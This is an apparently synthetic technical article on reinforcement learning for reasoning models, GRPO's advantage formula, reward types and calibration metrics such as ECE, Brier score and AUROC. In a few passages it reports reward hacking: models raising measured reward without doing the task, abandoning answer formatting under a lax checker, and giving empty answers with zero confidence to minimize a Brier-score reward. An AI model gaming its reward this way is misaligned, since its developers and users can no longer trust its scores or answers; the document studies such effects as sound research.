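# Calibration and extreme failures in reasoning language models

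## Reasoning models, their training rewards and what is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It learns to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score called the reward, and is adjusted to earn higher rewards. Developers usually report the model's accuracy, the share of test questions it gets right. Users also need to know how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right, how often it fails badly enough to do serious damage, and whether gains in accuracy came from better reasoning. Accuracy alone does not show these things, which all depend partly on the reward.

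### The training loop

Training starts from a base model, the model as it was before the reinforcement learning in question. A training program gives the model a question and samples several responses. The responses differ because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and only some may reach the right answer. The program scores each response, then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It repeats this over many batches of questions. Researchers call the model in training the policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses.

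The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled responses per question. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and later up to 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its responses also grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts, although the reward depended only on the final answer and some formatting. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A single such score for a whole response is called an outcome reward.

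The algorithm in that run was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, typically needs a second network about as large as the policy to predict how well a response will score, so that the training program can tell a good result from an expected one. GRPO does without the second network and compares each response with the others in its group:

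A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one response, the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group, and A is the advantage. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the update is.

Take a group of four responses of which one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. For right-or-wrong marks the standard deviation has a short form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make the centre of their analysis: with k correct responses out of G it is √(k(G − k)) / G, here √3 / 4, or about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that uses G − 1 in computing the standard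 deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5, in the same proportion.)

The program applies a response's advantage to every token in it. A solution that is correct until an error in its last line therefore gets −0.58 even on the tokens in its correct steps. The calculation does not include confidence, so a wrong answer gets −0.58 whether the model presents it as certain or hedges it.

If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and the group contributes nothing to training. Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a unanimous group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of answering the question correctly and G is the group size. At p = 0.25, a group of four is unanimous about 32% of the time and a group of sixteen about 1%. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would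 be unanimous. By the same formula, a question that the model gets wrong once in a thousand attempts produces a unanimous group of sixteen about 98% of the time, so training seldom has a failure to correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. By Bay and Yearick's accounting, and other things being equal, a question with 1 correct response out of 16 influences the model about 48% as much as a question with 8 correct when the division is used, and about 23% as much without it. Questions that the model nearly always gets right gain weight in the same way. GRPO with the division therefore does not quite maximize average accuracy, and two runs that are both called RLVR may be optimizing somewhat different things.

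### Types of reward

Rewards differ in how often they arrive and in what produces them. A sparse reward is one score for a whole response, while a dense reward comes at many points within it, such as after each step or even each token. A checked reward comes from a program that compares the response with a known answer or runs it against tests. A learned reward comes from a trained model, whose estimate can be wrong.

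| | Checked | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Exact answer check; unit tests | Rubric scored by a model; the model's own certainty |
| Dense | Share of sampled continuations that reach the known answer | Process reward model |

Exact answer checks and unit tests are the simplest training rewards. DeepSeek's training required the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the reference. For programming problems, the code had to pass a set of test cases. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable and difficult to exploit when the checker is trustworthy, which takes some care to ensure. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a checker that accepted the last number in a response when it found no boxed answer, and their models gradually stopped boxing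 answers. A stricter checker stopped this without lowering accuracy. A larger limitation is that many domains have no accessible correct answer to check against, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). They add that a single reward at the end is too sparse to refine the intermediate steps.

A checked reward can be made dense, with credit for each passage of a response, but this requires generating many more tokens. Singh and colleagues cut each response at five places and sampled up to four continuations from each cut. They used the share of continuations that reached the correct answer to estimate how promising the solution was at that point. If three of four continuations succeed from the cut before a passage and one of four from the cut after it, the passage gets a credit of −0.5. With four continuations per cut, the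 continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method scored 1.5 percentage points higher than plain GRPO after equal numbers of updates, but 14.3 points lower for equal tokens and 7.8 points lower for equal training time. It also scored lower for equal tokens on three other models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These were short mathematics solutions, and the two methods could compare differently on responses of tens of thousands of tokens, where a single reward at the end carries less information about each step.

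A process reward model (PRM) replaces the repeated sampling with a prediction. It takes the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that normalizes these scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores from that token to the end of the response. A PRM learns from labelled steps, which human experts can supply. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an alternative in which a second model completes the solution several times from each step, and the label is the fraction of completions that reach the reference answer. Human labels and these automatic labels may measure different things. Liu and colleagues distinguish a step's correctness from its value, meaning its expected contribution to the final answer, so a correct step can have little value.

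Rubrics make it possible to reward qualities that no program can check. A rubric for a proof might require that the solution state its assumptions, cover every case and justify the main inequality, and a model then marks each item. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier methods that merge these marks into one number for the whole response, which makes the reward sparse even though the rubric is detailed. The paper proposes scoring individual steps, a method that would belong in the lower right of the table.

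In the last entry, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for its own certainty, with no outside judgement. They measured how far the model's distribution over possible next tokens was from uniform at each token, averaged this over the response, and used the result in place of r in the GRPO formula. Training on 7,500 mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-3B from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. GRPO with correct answers reached 63.6%, a surprisingly small difference. But the reward rises with certainty whether the answer is right or wrong, so the method can help only as long as the model's more certain responses also tend to be its better ones.

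Developers often combine rewards. To train the final DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used checks on reasoning tasks and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It did not use learned reward models on the reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

### Calibration, extreme failures and reasoning ability

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. The model may state its confidence, or an evaluator may compute it from the model's token probabilities. Evaluators can score calibration with several formulas.

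An extreme failure is one whose harm or cost exceeds a stated threshold. Its frequency is the number of extreme failures divided by the number of answers or tasks in which one could have occurred. This frequency depends heavily on where the evaluator sets the threshold.

Reasoning ability is harder to observe, so evaluators infer it from accuracy on multi-step problems or from the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k). In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn that a benchmark gain may come from peculiarities of the training pipeline instead of improved reasoning.

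A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, its user acts on every answer with at least 90% confidence, and acting on a wrong answer does enough harm to count as an extreme failure. The figures below are invented and use the number of correct answers as a simple measure of reasoning ability.

| Model | Confidence | Correct answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Extreme failures |
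|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% on 50 questions, 30% on the other 50 | 45 + 15 = 60 | 0 points | 5 |
| After training, version A | 95% on all 100 | 75 | 20 points | 25 |
| After training, version B | 90% on all 100 | 90 | 0 points | 10 |

Version A gets more questions right than the original model, but its calibration is worse and it causes five times as many extreme failures. Version B is right far more often than the original model and just as well calibrated, yet it causes twice as many extreme failures because the user now acts on 100 answers instead of 50. If the original model gave every answer 50% confidence, the user would act on none of them and there would be no extreme failures, but its confidence would be 10 points below its accuracy. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and how harmful it is to leave a question to someone else.

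### Three meanings of "catastrophic failure"

Writers on language models use "catastrophic failure" for at least three different events. One is a confident error with serious consequences, as when a model gives a wrong drug dose without expressing doubt and a nurse follows it. Another is a harmful output or action, such as a model supplying working instructions for a weapon or an agent (a model that operates software by itself) deleting a company's records. Weapon instructions do harm because they are correct, so a test that counts only wrong answers will miss them.

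The third event is the collapse of a training run, in which performance falls sharply as training continues. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that come from the model itself, such as its certainty or a majority vote among its own answers. Across the methods they compared, performance rose early and then declined at a point that depended on the method, although training on small datasets avoided the decline. Such training strengthens whatever the model already favours, and they write that it "fails catastrophically" when the model's initial confidence does not match correctness. A similar decline can also occur with checked rewards. When Singh and colleagues gave their continuation-based reward a large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training, while responses were about as long as in healthier runs.

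Serious confident errors and harmful outputs or actions are properties of a model, and evaluators count them per answer, conversation or task. Collapse is a property of a training run, so it only makes sense to count it per run. Adding three collapses in twenty runs to three dangerous answers in twenty thousand gives no meaningful total, and neither rate predicts the other. A developer can notice a collapse, discard the run and release an earlier version of the model, so that users never encounter the failure, and a run whose reward rises smoothly to the end can still produce a model that gives the wrong drug dose with full confidence.

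## Reading a model's confidence and scoring it

An evaluator can get different confidences from the same model on the same question. A model might write "95%" after its answer, give the tokens of that answer a probability of 0.999, and reach the same answer in only six of ten attempts. Researchers call all three numbers "confidence", so a calibration score means little until the reader knows which one the evaluator scored.

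### Stated numbers

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) does this with an RLVR model that had never learned to state a confidence. The paper appends the start of a sentence about confidence to the finished response, and the model fills in a number from 0 to 100. This takes a few extra tokens and works on any model that produces text.

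The confidence values that models state tend to be coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning. Its stated confidences clustered on the same handful of values for correct and wrong answers. This limits where a user can set a cut-off for acting only on the more confident answers. On programming problems, three trained versions of the model allowed between 10 and 17 cut-offs. One of them gave its highest value to half of its answers, so no cut-off could select only the top quarter.

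Some of the lost detail remains in the token probabilities. Before writing the digit after "0.", the model gives some probability to each of the ten digits. Fan and colleagues averaged the digits, weighted by these probabilities, instead of using the one the model wrote. On mathematics, this ranked the GRPO-trained version's answers better, raising its AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864. (AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give.) The average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.192.

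### Token probabilities

An evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities can compute a confidence without generating anything more. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use the common version that multiplies them over the whole response:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product of a model's token probabilities is hard to interpret for long reasoning. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports that models typically give their chosen tokens probabilities above 0.99, yet a thousand tokens at 0.99 each multiply to about 0.00004. Evaluators therefore often average per token, or use only the tokens of the final answer. Both methods measure how likely the model was to write the text, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, a model that could equally well write "3.5" or "7/2" splits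 its probability between two correct answers.

Reasoning creates a further problem for answer tokens. The probability that a model gives an answer to a question is a sum over all the reasoning it might write first:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

An evaluator who reads the probabilities of the answer tokens in one response sees only the last factor, for the one line of reasoning the model happened to produce. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem conclude that the total is 71 and 40% conclude that it is 63. Once a solution contains the words "so the total is 71", the model has little left to do but copy the number, so 71 gets a probability near 1. The same happens to 63 in a solution that reaches that total. Neither probability reflects the model's uncertainty about which solution it would write.

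Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that take both images and text. When the models reasoned, their answer-token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably, even where accuracy improved. The effect was larger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that its developers had trained to reason. The length of the reasoning did not explain the effect, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. Models may also settle on an answer long before they write it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) places that point 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, both open models.

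How much ranking information remains seems to depend on the training. Damani and colleagues measured answer-token probabilities on MATH-500 for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC was 0.79 for the version trained on questions about facts and 0.54 for the version trained on mathematics. Both versions' probabilities were far too high, with average gaps from accuracy of 0.55 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

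### Agreement between samples

The third method samples K responses to the same question and uses the share that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. In the example above, this share would settle near 0.6, so it recovers the uncertainty that the answer tokens' probabilities no longer showed. Welch and colleagues found that this measure stayed reliable when models reasoned, and often became more reliable.

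The main drawback of measuring confidence by agreement between samples is the computation required, because every sample is another complete line of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Some variants stop sampling once enough answers agree, though *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes them for treating every response as equally informative. Agreement is also a coarse measure when there are few samples, since two can only yield 50% or 100%. The evaluator needs answers short enough to compare, which rules out most proofs and essays. Agreement can also be complete when the answer is wrong, if the model misreads the question the same way every time.

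Del and colleagues compared agreement, stated confidence, and a plain average of the two in three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. The table gives the AUROC in each field.

| | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Average of both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
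| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either one alone, so combining the signals is the most efficient use of compute for anyone who can generate a second response. With several samples, the confidence applies to the majority answer, so the evaluator has to score it against that answer's accuracy.

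### Four scores, worked on ten answers

Suppose an evaluator has N answers, each with a confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers n:

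ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Positive calibration error, which Ma and colleagues report beside ECE, is the same sum over only those bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It therefore measures overconfidence alone. The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

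Lower is better for the first three, and higher is better for AUROC. Here are ten invented answers, six of them correct.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Sum of (c − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +0.20 | 0.910 |
| 75% | 2 | 1 | 50% | +0.25 | 0.625 |
| 65% | 2 | 2 | 100% | −0.35 | 0.245 |
| 25% | 2 | 0 | 0% | +0.25 | 0.125 |

With ten bins, each row has its own bin, and ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. Positive calibration error leaves out the third row, where the model was too cautious, so it is 0.18. The squared errors add up to 1.905, so the Brier score is 1.905 / 10 = 0.19. AUROC compares 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 4, so AUROC is (15 + 2) / 24 = 0.71.

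AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave the model's AUROC at 0.71. Del and colleagues chose it because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and the possible values of agreement change with the number of samples. AUROC is the right choice for comparing signals, but a user who takes "80%" at face value also needs about 80% of such answers to be correct.

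The Brier score depends on both the order and the scale of the confidences. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score is the sum of two weighted averages across bins: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and accuracy × (1 − accuracy). In the example, these terms are 0.0655 and 0.125. Replacing each of the four confidence levels with its true accuracy would reduce the first term to zero. The second term falls only if the model gets better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

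### A model that always gives 100%

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and recorded the confidence it stated. The last row below is calculated for a hypothetical model with the same accuracy that states 100% confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
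|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Always 100% | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If every confidence is 1, every answer falls in the top bin and ECE is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. A correct answer adds (1 − 1)² = 0 to the Brier score and a wrong one adds (1 − 0)² = 1, so the Brier score is the share of wrong answers, again 0.37. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The trained model's confidence therefore did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On the seven other test sets that Damani and colleagues used for this model, its ECE and Brier score also equal the share of wrong answers to two decimal places. Their histograms show nearly all its confidences between 90% and 100%. Asking the same model to analyse its uncertainty first only lowered ECE to 0.34, so the wording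 of the request explains little of the overconfidence.

RLVR lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose by 23 points. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. If that holds for the base model, its mean confidence was about 93%, and training raised it to about 100%. Had confidence stayed at 93%, ECE would have fallen further, to about 0.30. When Damani and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3-8B, accuracy had little room to rise and went from 61.1% to 62.7%, while ECE went up slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36.

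Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves, and they report positive calibration error to show overconfidence more clearly. That measure helps when underconfidence on some questions adds to ECE. It would not have helped here, because a model that is overconfident in every bin has the same value on both measures, and both fall when accuracy rises. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy shows the change, as does the drop in AUROC from 0.54 to 0.50.

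Other measures have the same weakness. Welch and colleagues used one that averages, over all possible cut-offs, the chance that a model answers and is wrong. On two sets of hard visual problems, this measure improved when the model reasoned because the model made fewer mistakes, even though two measures of ranking alone got worse.

### Bins, small tests and unlike questions

ECE depends on the number of bins. With five bins instead of ten, the answers above at 75% and 65% confidence would share a bin with an accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 70%. Overconfidence in one pair would then cancel underconfidence in the other, and ECE would drop from 0.25 to 0.15. With a single bin, ECE would be 0.11. The Brier score and AUROC would not change.

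Ten equal bins do not prevent this when a model rarely goes below 90%. Suppose it assigns 92% confidence to half its answers, all of which are right, and 98% to the other half, of which 90% are right. Both groups fall in the top bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%. ECE is then zero, although the model is more confident where it is more often wrong. Narrower bins would expose the problem, but they hold fewer answers, so chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives four answers 50% confidence, the gap in that bin will average 0.19, against about 0.04 with a hundred answers. An ECE reported without its bins and sample size is therefore hard to compare with other ECEs.

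Small tests make the other scores less certain as well. Each year's AIME exams have only 30 problems. Del and colleagues combined two years and found an AUROC of 0.664 for a single stated confidence, with a standard deviation of 0.076. On a mathematics set of 1,351 questions, the standard deviation was 0.010. The AIME figure still understates the uncertainty, because they redrew the model's responses but kept the questions fixed. Fan and colleagues sampled eight responses to each AIME problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but still leaves only 30 problems per year.

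Comparing models' calibration can be unfair when some decline to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always with 90% confidence, and gets 60 right, for an ECE of 0.30. A second version would get the same questions right but declines 40 hard ones, including 10 it would have got right. It answers the other 60 with the same 90% confidence and gets 50 right, for an ECE of 0.07. Users benefit from seeing fewer errors, but the second version's confidence is no more accurate on the questions that both answer. An evaluator can compare the models only on those shared questions, or require both to answer everything. Damani and colleagues required answers from a model that had earned partial reward for abstaining, and measured an ECE of 0.31. That score describes the model's confidence but not how it would behave in use.

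A strict marking rule can also make a model look overconfident when it is confident in an answer that most people would accept. On HotpotQA, the answer had to match the reference exactly, so "French" would count as wrong where the reference was "Lithuanian-born French".

The same RLVR model had a mean ECE of 0.46 on six test sets outside its training, but its ECE was only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and 0.88 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its confidence was near 100% throughout both sets, but it got 90.8% of the first right and 12.4% of the second. Damani and colleagues call the CommonsenseQA result "deceptively strong calibration". A version they trained with a reward for accurate confidence had a worse ECE on CommonsenseQA, at 0.30. Because 91.3% of its answers were correct, overconfidence could account for at most 0.09 of that ECE,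 so this version was mostly too cautious. Its AUROC was 0.73, against 0.50 for the RLVR model, which made it clearly more useful for deciding which answers to check.

Pooling answers from different sets before computing ECE can hide miscalibration that averaging the sets' separate ECEs would reveal. If a model gives 80% confidence everywhere, gets every question right in one set and gets 60% right in another set of equal size, the pooled ECE is zero, even though each set has an ECE of 0.20. Very rare errors barely affect ECE with either method, since a confident error on one question in ten thousand can move it by at most about 0.0001.

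### Scores to report together

Each of the four scores can look good for a model whose confidence is useless. The models in this table are deliberately extreme, and the scores are calculated with ten equal bins.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
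| 63% on every answer | 63% | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Empty answers with 0% confidence | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The second model's confidence scores rank its answers perfectly, but a user who takes them literally will trust all its mistakes. The third has no calibration error, but its scores can't help anyone choose between two answers. The last example comes from a real experiment, in which Damani and colleagues trained a model only to minimize its Brier score and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

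An evaluation should therefore report accuracy, the share of questions attempted, mean confidence, ECE with its bins, positive calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC, all for the same answers and separately for each test set. Accuracy shows whether a model has stopped answering, and mean confidence shows whether ECE fell because the model stated lower confidence or only because it got more answers right. Positive calibration error separates overconfidence from underconfidence, which usually have different consequences. AUROC shows whether a confidence cut-off can filter out mistakes. The Brier score is easiest to interpret beside accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score a model would get by always giving its own accuracy as its confidence. At 63% accuracy that is 0.23, so the RLVR model's 0.37 was worse than it would have scored by stating 63% confidence for every answer.

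In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state accurate confidence on factual questions. Its accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. The small gain in accuracy cannot explain drops that large. Giving every answer 35.8% confidence would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the new confidences must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, or from about 58% to 2.5% of all answers. These last figures need some caution, because the paper defines such errors by their confidence but also describes a model that sorted them without regard to confidence.

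## What rewards for correct answers do to confidence

A 0/1 outcome reward scores a lucky guess the same as a careful derivation, and gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a confident error. Its effect on confidence depends on how the model expresses doubt. The reward directly discourages abstaining and tends to concentrate token probabilities on fewer responses, but it does not consistently raise or lower the confidence percentages a model states.

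### Guessing pays better than abstaining

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a model with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero. Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to a hard question, of which 12 are abstentions and 4 are guesses, and one guess is correct. The correct guess gets an advantage of 3.87, and the other 15 responses get −0.26 each. The average advantage of the four guesses is +0.77, so the update makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely, even though three of the guesses were wrong. An abstention can never get a positive advantage, because no response in the group can have a lower reward.

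Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call the rise in answered questions "attempt inflation". They illustrate it with results from *Thinking Out Loud* by Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA. The two papers also share two authors, so they count as one piece of evidence. The distilled models in the table learned to reason by imitating responses from DeepSeek-R1, and the RL models are distilled models with further reinforcement learning. Accuracy and ECE cover only the questions that all models in the same family answered.

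| Model | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, distilled | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, distilled, then RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, distilled | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, distilled, then RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
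| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning models left more than 90% fewer questions unanswered than the instruction-tuned model, and they were slightly less accurate on the questions that model had answered. Nearly all of this difference existed before reinforcement learning, which only changed the number of unanswered questions from 102 to 103. The reward may have had an indirect effect, since the distilled models imitated a model that had received such training. The distilled models also started from Qwen2.5 base models rather than the instruction-tuned versions in the table, so they may never have learned to decline a question.

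The extra answers were mostly wrong. The 14B RL model answered at least 1,033 questions that the instruction-tuned model had declined, and got 2.75% of them right. Its average stated confidence on these answers was roughly 70%. DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% right on the questions that only it had answered, with an average confidence of at most 49%.

DeepSeek-R1 was also better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on the questions both answered. Accuracy rose by 7 points and ECE fell by 18, so higher accuracy explains less than half of the improvement in calibration. If both models were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence fell from about 77% to 66%. The improvement cannot all be attributed to the reward, because DeepSeek-R1 is not a direct continuation of DeepSeek-V3 and the two differ in more than reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also do not always attempt more questions. Zeng and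 colleagues cite a comparison by Wei and colleagues in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

### Concentrating probability on one response

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of the reward. For one question, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses:

expected reward = Σ P(response | question), summed over correct responses

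The expected reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the model gives wrong responses no probability. One way to achieve this is to put all the probability on a single correct response. If confidence means the probability of the whole response, the model's confidence in that response is then 1.

The proof doesn't support the paper's claim that every optimum has this form, because any mixture of correct responses also earns 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over a hundred correct solutions would score just as well, so the reward permits the collapse but doesn't require it. Chance may still lead there, since each update strengthens only the correct responses that the program happened to sample, and nothing in the reward restores the others. The argument also leaves out two terms that developers often add to training: an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses,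 and a penalty for moving away from the base model. Either one would favour some mixtures over others.

The model in this argument answers every training question correctly, so a confidence of 1 would be accurate on those questions. Ma and colleagues reason that overconfidence appears on other questions, because a model with extreme probabilities on a training question will have similarly extreme ones on questions close to it, where its answer may be wrong. This is plausible, but the proof does not establish how close the questions have to be.

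To test the effect, they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO for about 120 steps, with the model's long-reasoning mode off and no penalty for leaving the base model. On AIME 2024, mean confidence from token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, averaged over five mathematics sets, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (The paper's text gives these two figures while discussing AIME 2024, but its detailed results list 0.431 and 0.505 for that exam.)

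The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. A mean confidence near 0.9 is probably a per-token average, since the product of token probabilities over a whole response would be tiny, so this model was far from putting all its probability on one response. The calibration errors also do not fit the paper's formulas. Positive calibration error is one part of ECE and cannot exceed it, yet the results for AIME 2024 after training list a positive calibration error of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.370. AUROC, which avoids these problems of scale, fell on four of the five sets.

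A percentage that a model states after its answer is different because the answer is already fixed. The reward is the same whether the model adds "60%" or "99%", so over many samples the updates to those words cancel out. Often the model never states a confidence during training, so there is nothing to update. Either way, stated confidence can change only as a side effect of other changes to the model, which may be why the results for it vary so much.

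### When the outcome is random

When outcomes are random, a 0/1 reward leads to overconfidence even on the training questions. Suppose a model predicts whether an experiment will succeed, and experiments of that kind succeed 70% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it says "yes" in 70% of its responses, and 0.70 if it always says "yes". The best policy therefore gives "yes" a probability of 1, although it is right only 70% of the time.

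Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they trained on seven tasks and on judging its own answers. They measured confidence on some tasks by the probabilities of the answer labels, and on others by the probability of "Yes" against "No" when they asked the model if its answer was correct. After GRPO, confidence on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, stayed low where the model was usually wrong and jumped once accuracy passed about 50%. A right-or-wrong reward for these judgements would encourage this pattern, because "Yes" has the higher expected reward whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

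Supervised training on the same data gave a lower ECE than GRPO, 0.034 against 0.135. Supervised training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Averaged over many similar cases, this penalty is lowest when the probability matches the actual frequency, which would be 0.7 in the experiment example.

### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

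A developer can instead ask the model for a probability and reward it for being close to the truth. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, did this for yes-or-no events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so training should produce calibrated predictions. It did with PPO and RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the mean of the others in its group. But training with GRPO produced extreme overconfidence.

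For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the responses in a group give 70% while the other half give 90%.

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for stating 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of stating 90%, without division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
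| Advantage of stating 90%, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

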